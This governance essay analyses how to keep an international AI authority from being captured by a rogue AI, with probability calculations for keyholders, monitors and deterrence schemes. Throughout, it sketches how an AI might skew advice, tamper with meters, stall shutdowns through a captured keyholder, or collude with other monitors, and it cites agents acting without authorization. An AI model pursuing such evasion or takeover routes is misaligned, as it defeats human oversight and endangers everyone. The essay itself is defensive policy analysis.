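Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) compares the coalition of democracies that the institute tentatively favors with an American project, regulated private companies and a global project led by the UN. Involving several governments would make it harder for one country to establish a dictatorship, but could make secrets harder to keep. A UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, which could reduce racing. But it would require more concessions to authoritarian countries,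 and a Security Council stalemate could paralyze it.

Adding members to an authority doesn't necessarily mean an AI has to capture more of them. Forethought's plan has nine founding countries, but the United States has 52 percent of the votes and can decide most questions alone. An AI that controlled the American government would therefore control most of the project's decisions. Only major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI or whether to release a model, would also need the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

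A world authority that only polices AI would be less valuable to capture than any of these projects. More of its benefit would come from stopping leaks, and the ten-state example favors a single authority for that purpose. But to get that benefit, it would have to find the projects its own members were hiding.

One reader doubted that governments would be so honest. Spies in a joint project could pass all its findings to secret data centers in Washington or Moscow, and governments might put more effort into the secret projects than the shared one. If an authority prevented none of the leaks in the ten-state example but still had a 5 percent chance of capture, the total risk would be 22.4 percent, which is higher than with no authority.

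## Designs meant to keep a central authority from being captured

How easily an AI could capture a central authority depends partly on the authority's design. Its founders could give it fewer powers, or give people outside it control over some of them. Most such designs make the authority harder to take over, but also slower to act or easier to block.

### A short list of forbidden acts

The authority's charter could forbid a few acts, such as training a very large model outside a registered data center, and leave everything else to national governments. Bostrom notes that his argument supports preventive policing only against acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of.

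A narrow mandate reduces what a captor gains, because a body that can only close unregistered data centers has no police to send after dissidents. It doesn't make the authority any harder to capture.

The Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed after the Second World War, would have had a mandate of this kind. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department, with consultants led by David Lilienthal, set out the plan in *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The Authority would have owned the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. The consultants did not want it to take over "any more activities than are essential for purposes of security", so the plan let universities and companies run small research reactors.

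Under the plan, it would be illegal for anyone but the authority to mine uranium, and inspectors would not have to prove that a violator wanted a bomb. A ban on unregistered training runs could work the same way, which would leave a corrupt inspector less room for judgment.

But new discoveries can make a safe activity dangerous. The consultants wanted the Authority to do its own research on atomic explosives so that it would learn of such discoveries first. They left open which changes to the list would need approval from member nations or a UN body, and which the Authority could make by itself.

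Deciding who may change the computing threshold is harder for AI, because more efficient training keeps lowering the amount of computing power needed to build a dangerous system. If the authority can lower the threshold itself, a captor can lower it until the rules cover ordinary office computers. If every member has to agree, one government can keep the threshold too high. An AI that advises the authority on the threshold could also skew its advice so that its own work stays permitted.

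### Structured transparency

Officials with a narrow mandate can still misuse the data they collect. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes systems that would enforce in advance who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example because it shows whether a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside.

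Their framework has five components, which an authority could apply to data centers as follows:

- Input privacy. The system processes readings that its operators cannot see.
- Output privacy. Inspectors cannot work backwards from the result to a company's secrets.
- Input verification. Digital signatures show that the readings came from the right meters.
- Output verification. An outside auditor can confirm that the system did the agreed calculation.
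- Flow governance. Nobody can change what the system collects or calculates without the consent of the agreed parties.

Keyholders can calculate with numbers that none of them can see. For example, three countries might want to know how many AI chips they have in total without revealing their own numbers. Each country splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, so a country with 500 chips might use 900, −1,200 and 800. Each country then gives one piece to each of three keyholders. Each keyholder adds up the pieces it receives and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total number of chips, but each keyholder has seen only random numbers.

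Secure multi-party computation extends this idea to more complicated calculations, such as checking whether anyone has exceeded a limit. In the chip example, all three keyholders would have to collude to discover a country's number, so a hacker who broke into one keyholder's computer would get nothing useful, and a blackmailed official could not look up a rival's data centers.

It also helps with what Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem. An auditor usually has to see everything that the people being audited see, and so becomes another target for corruption. With these tools, an auditor could test the records for signs of fraud and learn only the result. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the framework to AI and points out that small actors could audit information they cannot see. Norway or Kenya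 could in principle check the monitoring of American data centers without receiving any American secrets.

The main drawback is performance. Some of the methods need heavy computation even for simple tasks, and multi-party computation needs many messages between the parties. In 2020 the field still lacked general-purpose software for widespread use. Comparing chip registers and power readings looks much more practical than analyzing billions of encrypted video feeds. Trask and colleagues warn that privacy tools can reduce accountability, and that a perfectly encrypted system can still serve a bad purpose.

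Bostrom suggests structured transparency as a safeguard against the misuse of mass surveillance. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that does its job and is also "somewhat resistant" to misuse, but he leaves open how likely this is in practice.

Encryption should hold against an AI as well as against people if the mathematics is sound. An AI would more likely look for mistakes in the software or tamper with the meters. If it controls a meter, the system will put a valid signature on a false reading. Secrecy could then help the AI, because fewer people would see the readings and notice something odd. Ericsson's engineers found the wiretaps in Athens because they could look inside the system.

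### How many keyholders must agree

An authority could also require several keyholders to consent before it opens a file or closes a data center. Suppose it has five keyholders, and an AI has an independent 10 percent chance of capturing each one. The AI seizes control of the system if it captures the required number of keyholders, and it can block any action if it leaves too few honest ones to meet that number.

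| Consents required, out of five | Chance of seizure | Chance of paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If the rule requires consent from three of the five keyholders, the AI needs three captured keyholders either to act or to block action. The chance of each is therefore the same: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9 percent. If the rule requires consent from all five, the chance of seizure falls to 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent. But a single captured keyholder can then block any action, and the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

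Cryptography can enforce a rule that three of five keyholders must act together, without relying on anyone's good behavior. A computer can hide a secret key as the point where a random parabola crosses the vertical axis, and give each keyholder one other point on the curve. Any three of these points determine the parabola and so reveal the key. Two points reveal nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a parabola that passes through both.

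#### Why paralysis may be enough

Requiring all five keyholders to consent looks like the best protection against seizure, but it also lets one captured keyholder delay action. A rogue AI may have no use for the authority's powers. If it is training a more powerful successor in a hidden data center, it may only need the data center to stay open for three months. A captured keyholder could delay the closure that long by asking for another study. This would attract less attention than a seizure, because international bodies often fail to agree.

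The best rule therefore depends on how much worse seizure would be than paralysis. With these figures, requiring four consents is better than requiring three only if seizure is more than nine times as bad as paralysis, and requiring all five is better than requiring four only if it is more than 729 times as bad. Someone who expects a captured authority to rule forever might think seizure is that much worse, but not if paralysis would let a rogue AI rule forever.

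Adding keyholders can reduce the risk of both seizure and paralysis. With nine keyholders, five of whom must agree, each risk falls to about 0.09 percent, provided the four added keyholders are as hard to capture and as independent as the original ones.

The authority could also require more keyholders for more drastic decisions. Two might be enough to suspend a suspicious training run for a week, while closing the data center permanently would take four. An AI would then have only a 0.05 percent chance of being able to block a suspension. It would have an 8.1 percent chance of being able to order a false one, but that would do less harm because it would expire after a week.

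A more drastic solution is to make chips stop working when the keyholders cannot agree. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a RAND Corporation proposal for chips that would run only with a special license. If the keyholders had to renew the licenses every month, a deadlock would eventually stop the rogue AI's chips along with everyone else's. But if renewal required the consent of four out of five keyholders, two captured keyholders could threaten to shut down the world's banks and hospitals. RAND also expected such chips to take several years to develop and deploy, and older chips would still run without a license.

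#### Five keyholders with one adviser

All these figures hold only if the keyholders decide independently. If all five always follow the same AI adviser, it can mislead them all at once, as it could a whole council, so requiring more consents would not help. The adviser could also block any action by telling everyone to refuse.

Even a 2 percent chance that the shared adviser is disloyal would raise the chance of seizure under the five-consent rule from 0.001 percent to about 2 percent. Even keyholders who live in different countries and have never met would need different advisers and sources of information to be as independent as the calculation requires, and they might also need to make some decisions without AI.

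### Separate bodies for monitoring, enforcing and owning AI

Founders could also divide the authority's main powers among separate institutions. An inspectorate would look for forbidden projects, a second body would close them, and a third would own any advanced AI that the members wanted to share. An AI that captured one of these institutions would not gain the powers of the other two.

If an AI has an independent 10 percent chance of capturing each of the three bodies, it has a 0.1 percent chance of capturing all three but a 27 percent chance of capturing at least one, and one may be enough. A captured inspectorate could hide a data center from honest enforcers, or use false evidence to send them to one that has broken no rules. Separation is a good defense only if the enforcers can check the evidence themselves.

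The 1946 plan for an Atomic Development Authority included a check of this kind. The Authority could inspect the reactors it had licensed, but if it suspected a secret plant elsewhere, it might have to present its evidence to the International Court, which could then ask the government concerned to let the inspectors in. A UN body, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies.

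However, Lilienthal's consultants argued strongly against separating inspection from development. They doubted that an agency with only police work to do would attract good scientists or keep up with the technology. They thought people who designed reactors would be better at recognizing an illegal one, and could build the legal ones so that theft was easy to detect. The same is probably true of AI, since someone who has never trained an advanced model may not know what a developer could be hiding.

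Hastings-Woodhouse would have separate staff measure the risks of an AGI project and decide what to do about them, because rivalry with other countries could distort people's judgment of the danger. A 1983 US National Research Council report she discusses, mainly about hazardous chemicals, wanted a clear distinction between the two tasks but stopped short of recommending separate staff because they might not communicate well. She would hold frequent joint meetings to keep them in touch.

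Separate bodies are a weaker defense against an AI than against a corrupt official, because an AI can work in several places at once. If all three bodies use the same model, a hidden loyalty in it could affect all of them. Three bodies would also act more slowly than one, so an escaped AI could keep copying itself while the second body reviews the first one's evidence.

### Plants spread among nations

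The consultants also asked what would happen if a government seized the Authority's plants. They did not expect the Authority to be able to fight back, since a UN guard could be "little more than a token" against the host country's army.

Instead, they wanted the charter to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations so that no nation would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own territory. If a nation did seize them, its rivals would have similar plants within their own borders and could respond alone or together. They would also know from the seizure that it was preparing for war. This arrangement would still work if the Authority or the whole UN collapsed.

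Dispersal would reduce the reward for a seizure, though it would not prevent one. Suppose an AI authority has equal amounts of computing power in five countries. A government that seizes the share on its territory gets 20 percent, and the other four can use the remaining 80 percent against it. With only two host countries, it would get half. The consultants also wanted other safeguards, such as small stockpiles and material in a form unsuitable for bombs, so that a country that seized a plant could not use it immediately.

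The drawbacks include duplicate plants and a long, awkward transition. At first, all the important plants would still be in the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured Americans that if the plan broke down during the transition, their country would be in a favorable position. That advantage gave other countries reason for concern. An AI authority could have a similar problem, because the United States has great influence over the supply of advanced chips.

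Nobody tried the plan. According to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to Acheson's covering letter (1946), President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present it to the UN, Baruch changed its terms, and the Soviet Union rejected the new version. This history provides little evidence about whether dispersal would have worked.

Dispersal would work much better against an army than against an AI. Soldiers have to occupy each building, and everyone can see them do it. An AI that controlled the shared software might take over all the data centers on the same day without anyone noticing. Countries would then lose both the warning and the independent facilities that the 1946 plan relied on.

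Models are also easier to copy than plutonium, and every site that holds a complete model gives thieves another chance to steal it. Dispersal therefore makes more sense for chips than for finished models. Dispersal would help most against an AI if each site ran different software and had a local crew who could cut the power by hand.

### Monitoring AIs from unrelated developers

An authority that needs AI to read its data could use several models from developers with no ties to one another. Each model would receive the raw data, and human inspectors would look at anything that any model flagged. This mainly protects against an AI that runs the monitoring system, or one that is secretly loyal to a faction.

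If three monitors each have an independent 10 percent chance of being disloyal, the chance that all three would hide the same data center is at most 0.1 percent. But three monitors also raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 1 percent of 100,000 honest reports a day, and their mistakes are independent, inspectors will have almost 3,000 false alarms to check each day, compared with 1,000 from a single monitor.

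A single disloyal monitor could also raise false alarms about a rival. There is a 27 percent chance that at least one monitor is disloyal, so people would have to examine the evidence before closing anything. If there were too many alarms to examine properly, they might start closing whatever two of the monitors agreed on, and an AI would then need to capture only two.

The monitors could still share a flaw, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods and chips. Capable monitors might also make a deal with one another, as the American and Chinese AIs do in the AI 2027 scenario. The authority could make such a deal harder by keeping the monitors from communicating and replacing them at unpredictable times.

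The design also needs several independent developers with models good enough to catch one another, so the authority cannot confine advanced AI to a single laboratory. Letting several organizations build it means accepting some of the risk of leaks that the authority exists to prevent.

### Seven safety features for a centralized project

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance about what the US government should do if it took control of all American AGI development. She takes no position on whether it should take control. Her report recommends seven safety features, several of which would also make such a project harder to capture.

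| Feature | How it would work | How it could help against capture |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report at regular intervals, after large increases in computing power, and when dangerous abilities appear. They also have a protected way to dissent. | A manager or AI would find it harder to keep a warning from the leadership. |
| Pause protocols | Any technical worker can halt training briefly. Longer pauses need more senior approval. | One honest person could interrupt a takeover. |
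| Board oversight | Civilian technical experts must approve new training runs and internal uses of a model. | A captor would have to win over many members, not one director. |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team audits the safety work, and another estimates the danger. | Each team might notice what the other had missed. |
| Geopolitics division | A separate body follows rival countries and plans for crises, including a coup inside the project. | Developers could not so easily exaggerate a foreign threat. |
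| Verification project | Researchers develop ways to check compliance with treaties, such as chips with built-in limits. | Other countries could check what the project was doing. |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how much authority AI researchers have and how far they may speed up the work. | An AI would have fewer chances to take over the project's work. |

The pause protocols include a rare safeguard against persuasion by the AI. The project would appoint an officer to carry out any order to stop training. While on duty, the officer would have no contact with the model, so the model could not talk the officer out of stopping the training. Senior staff might take turns in the job.

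But the officer would also be a single point of failure. Hastings-Woodhouse makes him the only intermediary, even for an order from the president, because the data centers would have no outside connection for switching them off. If there were a 10 percent chance that he was absent or corrupt, the order would have a 10 percent chance of failing. If either of two officers could stop the training, and their failures were independent, that chance would fall to 1 percent.

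Stopping is easier than restarting, because one worker can begin a pause but the board needs a supermajority to resume training or use a new model internally. This suits a laboratory, because a deadlocked board keeps a possibly dangerous model switched off. The same voting rule could be disastrous in a body that has to stop other people's projects, since those projects would continue while the body was deadlocked.

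Speed is another problem. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modeling urgent warnings on CRITIC, an American system that in its first year cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. That might still be too slow if an AI could escape in minutes. She also notes that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it, so she wants a hard limit on the speed-up. She accepts that her rules could delay AGI because nobody can yet make a complete safety case for much more advanced systems.

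These features are mainly meant to prevent loss of control and misuse. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the wider dangers of concentrated power outside the scope of her report, although she would restrict the board to technical safety and have the project prepare for an internal coup. Her plan relies on institutions outside the project. Congress would give the board its legal authority, and a special inspector general might lead the audits. A world authority would need similar institutions that it did not control.

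### Whether a powerful authority would keep the checks

All of these designs could fail if the authority stopped following them. Forethought doubts that a powerful project would keep to rules about sharing access, or to checks and balances in general, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A monopoly, for example, may lose nothing by abolishing its audit team. Forethought had not seen any plan that came close to solving this problem.

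The authority could weaken its safeguards without openly breaking a rule. It could suspend audits during an emergency, merge two bodies to save money, and replace a retiring keyholder with somebody more agreeable. An AI captor could patiently obey every rule until it no longer needed anyone's help.

Founders can create some checks that the authority can't remove by changing its own rules. If five governments each hold a piece of a decryption key, the authority can repeal the rule requiring their consent and still be unable to read the data. Trask and colleagues point out that cryptography can prevent forbidden uses of data without relying on the threat of punishment afterwards. Likewise, if the data centers are in ten countries, repealing the rule about their location doesn't move them. To take control of the key or the data centers, the authority would have to overcome other governments,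 some of which have armies.

This answers part of Forethought's objection, but only for powers that the authority cannot replace. The authority might build a second monitoring system with no keyholders, or update the software to copy the readings before encrypting them. The intruders in Athens wiretapped phones by changing the software, without needing any change in the law. The keyholders would therefore need to control software updates as well as the data.

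Outsiders also need to be able to withhold something the authority depends on, such as money, electricity or new chips. An authority with its own chip factories and robot workforce might eventually need none of these, and an AI that captured it would have strong reason to reach that point quickly. The founders could forbid the authority to own such factories and robots, but others would have to enforce that rule before the authority became strong enough to ignore it.

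The more members can withhold from the authority, the less it can force them to do. A government that could cut off a captured authority's electricity could also do so to stop an honest one from closing the government's secret laboratory. Founders who want this safeguard have to accept that the strongest members may sometimes use it against an honest authority.

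## Ways to prevent rogue AI without a world authority

If founders cannot make a central authority both strong and hard to capture, they could try to stop a rogue AI without one. Several specialized agencies could share the work, rival states could threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, people everywhere could have better defenses, or AI systems could watch one another.

### Several agencies instead of one

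In international relations, a "regime complex" is a group of overlapping institutions that deal with the same issue. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI will have one, because the problems are too varied and relations between the great powers too difficult for any single body to manage.

The paper divides the work into four jobs: sharing scientific knowledge, agreeing on norms and standards, spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries, and protecting collective security, which includes preparing for artificial general intelligence. Governments would mostly expand existing institutions. Some institutions would admit every country, some would admit only like-minded governments, and some would also include companies and campaign groups. Collective security matters most for stopping a rogue AI, and it is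 probably the job that rival powers will find hardest to share. The institutions could inspect and warn, but national governments would have to act on the findings.

Earlier international agreements give some idea of how fast this could work. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) finds that large international bodies are slow to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. The comparison is a little unfair, because the later talks also covered services and patents, but a small group can clearly move faster. Even eight months would be far too slow once an AI had escaped, so the agencies would need inspection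 rights and emergency plans beforehand.

The evidence is mixed on whether dividing authority among several agencies prevents capture. Cihon and his coauthors cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and note that a central body makes lobbying cheaper because lobbyists have only one target. But with many agencies, a powerful lobby can send representatives to every meeting, while a small country can't. A capable AI might cover those meetings better than any company, since it could run a copy of itself for each one.

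Cihon and colleagues also point out that a regime complex fails completely only if all its institutions fail at once. But a single failure could still end an essential function, because the other institutions may be unable to take it over. If only one agency inspects data centers, its capture leaves nobody inspecting them, even if the standards agency is working well. A backup would require a second inspectorate, and duplicated effort is one of the drawbacks of having many agencies.

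Separate agencies can work against each other. The 1987 Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to switch from chemicals that damage the ozone layer to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction. Similarly, an agency that helped poorer countries obtain AI chips could make the chips harder for another agency to track.

States can also take an issue to whichever body suits them, a practice called forum shopping. When a UN trade body took up patents and copyright, rich countries moved the issue to the World Intellectual Property Organization and later to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. Forum shopping can also help, as when campaigners against landmines got their ban by leaving a slow forum for a new one. But a government that wanted to protect its AI companies could join a lax inspectorate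 and ignore a strict one, and no agency could compel it to join the strict one.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp think a well-designed central body could be worth having, but that a bad one could become entrenched and block better efforts. They don't conclude that fragmentation is better. They recommend watching whether the existing agencies begin to coordinate by themselves, as a collection of trade agreements did over decades as it grew into the World Trade Organization.

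### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Another proposal relies on the rivalry that makes agencies weak. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let that rival become dominant. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states threaten to wreck a project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

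The sabotage would start small, perhaps with a government secretly corrupting a rival's model. The government might then attack the rival's computers openly, then bomb its data centers, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's.

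The main forbidden act would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) considers this the most likely route to dominance over other countries. It is also a plausible route to losing control of the AI, since people would supervise very little of the work. A threat that deters intelligence recursion could therefore help prevent both outcomes.

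#### Whether anyone would know when to attack

Detecting that an AI project has become dangerous could take much longer than striking its data center, which a missile could reach within an hour. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that counting chips and data centers reveals too little, because a better algorithm might matter more. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed far less hardware than they expected.

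The United States might miss a breakthrough in China, or might attack China for stockpiling chips that were meant for an ordinary cloud computing service. Suppose one project in fifty is dangerous, and spies raise the alarm about 90 percent of dangerous projects and 5 percent of harmless ones. Almost three quarters of the alarms would then be false. Each government would also know that the other might attack by mistake, which would give both a reason to attack first.

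MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that its biggest problem is the lack of a clear, observable red line. AI systems are likely to take over research gradually, so there may never be a particular day on which a rival crosses the line. MIRI also thinks it is circular to hope that threats would force rivals to accept inspections, because a government needs to know what its rival is doing before it can threaten a response.

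Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to detect it, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. The reply is persuasive about attacks that everyone would notice, such as a national power cut, but less so about research inside a secret laboratory, where the government making the threat may not know that anything has happened.

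#### Whether the threat would be strong enough

Sabotage may only delay an AI project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to one from before the attack. A critique by MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. It also reports that in the war games its author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly, though the author admits that this is a small sample.

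Researchers at the RAND Corporation, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a more basic objection. A government that gives in to the threat loses its AI program. It would lose the same thing if it defied the threat and its rival attacked, so it might as well continue the program and hope its rival doesn't attack.

The threat of sabotage is more likely to deter a government that also fears losing control of its own AI. Suppose finishing the project is worth 100 to a government, stopping is worth 0, and the government loses an extra 25 in wasted money and damage if an attack succeeds. If the chance of a successful attack is p, continuing is worth 100(1 − p) − 25p, which is positive when p is below 80 percent. A government that feared losing control of its AI would value finishing less. If it valued finishing at 25, any chance of successful sabotage above 50 percent would be enough to deter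 it.

Punishing defiance more heavily means threatening more than the AI project, which makes war more likely. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that states' red lines on AI are unclear, and asks whether a company's scientists would be lawful targets. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that much of this danger comes from racing to superintelligence, and that states would be tempted to attack one another even if nobody had thought of MAIM. This seems right, but it is better support for their prediction that states will consider sabotage than for their claim that the threat can be made stable.

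The threat might not last either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which broadly favors deterrence over racing, warns that better surveillance and computer security could make quiet sabotage impossible, leaving only missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals take it as a hostile act. But a data center that is easy for foreign spies to enter is also more vulnerable to thieves, and perhaps to a rogue AI escaping.

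In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford is skeptical of the whole scheme. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two countries' AI programs are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursive AI development could quickly widen a small gap.

MAIM would have no central institution to capture, because each state would control its own means of sabotage. But an AI might still trick one government into destroying another's data centers by forging evidence that the rival had crossed the line. MAIM would also do little against an AI that had already escaped and copied itself. MIRI would prefer much earlier red lines, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, where violations are easier to see. This would sacrifice some of the benefits of advanced AI and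 closely resemble MIRI's proposed treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that deterrence will lead to agreements with inspections, so they and MIRI disagree mainly about whether threats are a safe way to reach them.

### Defensive technology in everyone's hands

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants inventors to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without putting a central authority in charge. He wants to avoid measures like Bostrom's "freedom tag" because "the center is often itself the source of risk".

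His main evidence is Covid-19. He says research funded by several major governments may have caused the pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The second example is better because the origin of the virus remains disputed. It shows how a mistake by a central body can spread to everyone who relies on it.

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Sewer monitors give early warning, pocket devices test the air for the new virus, and any modern hospital can make a vaccine from published instructions. Most buildings already filter their air. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when their device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies away. For this to work, the filters must already have prevented much of the spread. If the 60 percent stopped passing on the virus entirely and everyone else behaved as usual,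 the average number of people infected by each case would fall below one only if it had been below 2.5 beforehand.

The same approach could make it harder for a rogue AI to take over other people's computers. seL4, the core of an operating system, isolates each program from anything it doesn't have permission to use, and its designers have proved mathematically that this isolation holds. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* reports that seL4 protected autonomous systems against attack in a challenge run by DARPA, the American military's research agency.

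Defenses like these take years to install, but once in place they work without a vote. They are also hard to capture, because an AI that took over one hospital's air filters would not control any other hospital's. A shared flaw, such as a corrupt software update sent to every device at once, could still compromise them all.

But each defense blocks only certain attacks, and people usually improve their defenses after something has gone wrong. If a superintelligent AI defeated humanity on its first attempt, nobody would be left to improve them.

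#### What to do if there isn't enough time

Buterin says the most compelling objection to his original essay came from people who work on AI safety. They agreed that his defenses would be excellent if the world had fifty years, but thought AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. In that case, someone would also have to slow the dangerous work.

Buterin suggests starting with legal liability for people who use AI and companies that build it or offer it as a service. He would also consider liability for anyone whose equipment an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give every owner of a data center or biology laboratory a reason to secure it. But he thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt them from such rules.

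If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. A training run that normally takes three months would take two and a half years with a tenth of the computing power, and 25 years with a hundredth. Large-scale AI chips would contain a part that stopped them unless three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all signed a permit every week. Consumer devices would be exempt.

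This resembles the licensed chips that RAND proposed, except that the same signatures would keep every chip running. The bodies could not authorize one device without authorizing all of them, so a captor could not shut down its rivals and leave its own data centers on. An AI would have to capture all three bodies to prevent a pause. It could threaten a shutdown by capturing only one, but the shutdown would also stop the AI if it ran on these chips.

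The three bodies would bind every country on this one matter, and the chips would enforce their decision. Buterin's fallback is therefore a very narrow world authority with a single switch. It would need all the major chipmakers to take part, and it would not affect chips already in use.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

A rogue AI may be able to act faster than any official, so other AI systems might have to stop it. The Foresight Institute, which funds research on emerging technology, gives this as one reason to favor "multipolar" AI, in which many independent AI systems and human groups hold power. In an essay, the institute argues that a single organization would spend less looking for flaws in its AI than a field of competitors would, so the AI could deceive it more easily. Users have often found problems in released models that the developers' testers missed.

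A reader of the essay adds that people could trust a debate between two AIs more if the AIs had unrelated designs, because they would be less likely to conspire. The reader also imagines a conflict between two superintelligences, each too strong for people to defeat. Human help might still decide the winner, which would give people bargaining power.

One version of the idea would use many specialized AI services instead of a general superintelligence. Each would do a limited task, and together they could do almost everything. Tomašev and colleagues think such agents might combine into a patchwork AGI, and warn that it can be hard to tell which agent in a large group was responsible for a harm. They expect layers of protection to be robust only if they mostly fail for different reasons.

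#### Why the systems might cooperate against people

AI systems could watch each other constantly and still collude against their owners, as the American and Chinese AIs do in the scenario AI 2027. Tomašev and his coauthors note that agents can coordinate more easily because they may be copies of the same model and can exchange information extremely fast. In a real case, the OpenAI agents that broke into another company in the summer of 2026 cooperated on something their developer had not authorized. But they all belonged to one company, so they are weak evidence of how unrelated systems would behave.

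Suppose five AIs can take over only if none of them warns anybody, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of giving a warning. The chance that all five stay silent is 33 percent. With ten AIs, it falls to 11 percent. But if the AIs are copies that all make the same choice, the chance is 80 percent no matter how many there are.

The Foresight Institute hopes that AIs will become better at cooperating, because cooperation could help people escape situations in which everyone's self-interest leaves everyone worse off. Its essay describes programs that could read each other's code to check in advance that the other would keep its promises, so they could make agreements that would be too risky for two strangers. The same ability would help AIs plan a takeover, since each could check that the others would not report the plan. People would have no such way to prove to an AI that they would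 reward it for informing.

Whether this objection is decisive depends partly on how much the AIs' aims differ, and on whether an AI that informs on the others would expect people to win. Both are questions about future systems, and present evidence is little help in answering them. The approach would work best while people can still understand the AIs' reports and shut down any one of them without the others' permission.

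### Whether partial measures are enough

Bostrom's argument for a world authority relies on the claim that partial measures protect against only certain kinds of danger. That claim applies to all four of these approaches. For example, air filters don't stop cyberattacks, and nobody can sabotage a project they haven't noticed.

The objection is weaker if the goal is only to prevent rogue AI, because Bostrom wants protection against any dangerous invention, including those nobody has thought of. A measure that reliably stopped rogue AI would be enough, even if it did nothing about other dangers. The objection becomes stronger again if AI speeds up science, because even obedient AI systems might then help people discover other technologies that could destroy civilization.

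Defenders of partial measures can also reply that a partial measure nobody can capture may be better than a general one that somebody can. Suppose the risk of a rogue AI catastrophe is 20 percent if nobody does anything. A world authority would remove four fifths of that risk but have a 10 percent chance of being permanently captured, which would be just as bad. The total risk would then be about 14 percent. Partial measures that removed only two fifths of the original risk would be slightly better, leaving a risk of 12 percent.

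Different assumptions can easily reverse this result. If the authority's chance of capture were 5 percent, the total risk with the authority would be about 9 percent, and the authority would be better. It would also be better if the original risk were 50 percent, since the total would be 19 percent with the authority and 30 percent with the partial measures.

The reply also works better for secure software and vaccines, which have nobody in command for an AI to win over. It works less well for international agencies, because an AI could influence their officials, and for groups of AIs, because they could share a hidden loyalty. Sabotage has no central command either, but it might cause a war, and any comparison with a world authority should count that risk as well as the risk of capture.

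States could use all four approaches together. If each stopped 30 percent of rogue AIs, and they failed independently, 24 percent would get past all four. But inspectors and saboteurs both rely on advanced AI needing large data centers, which are hard to hide. If cheaper training made those data centers unnecessary, both approaches could fail, and 49 percent would get past the remaining two. A world authority that monitored only data centers would have the same problem. It would then need wider surveillance, which would be far more valuable to anyone who captured the authority.
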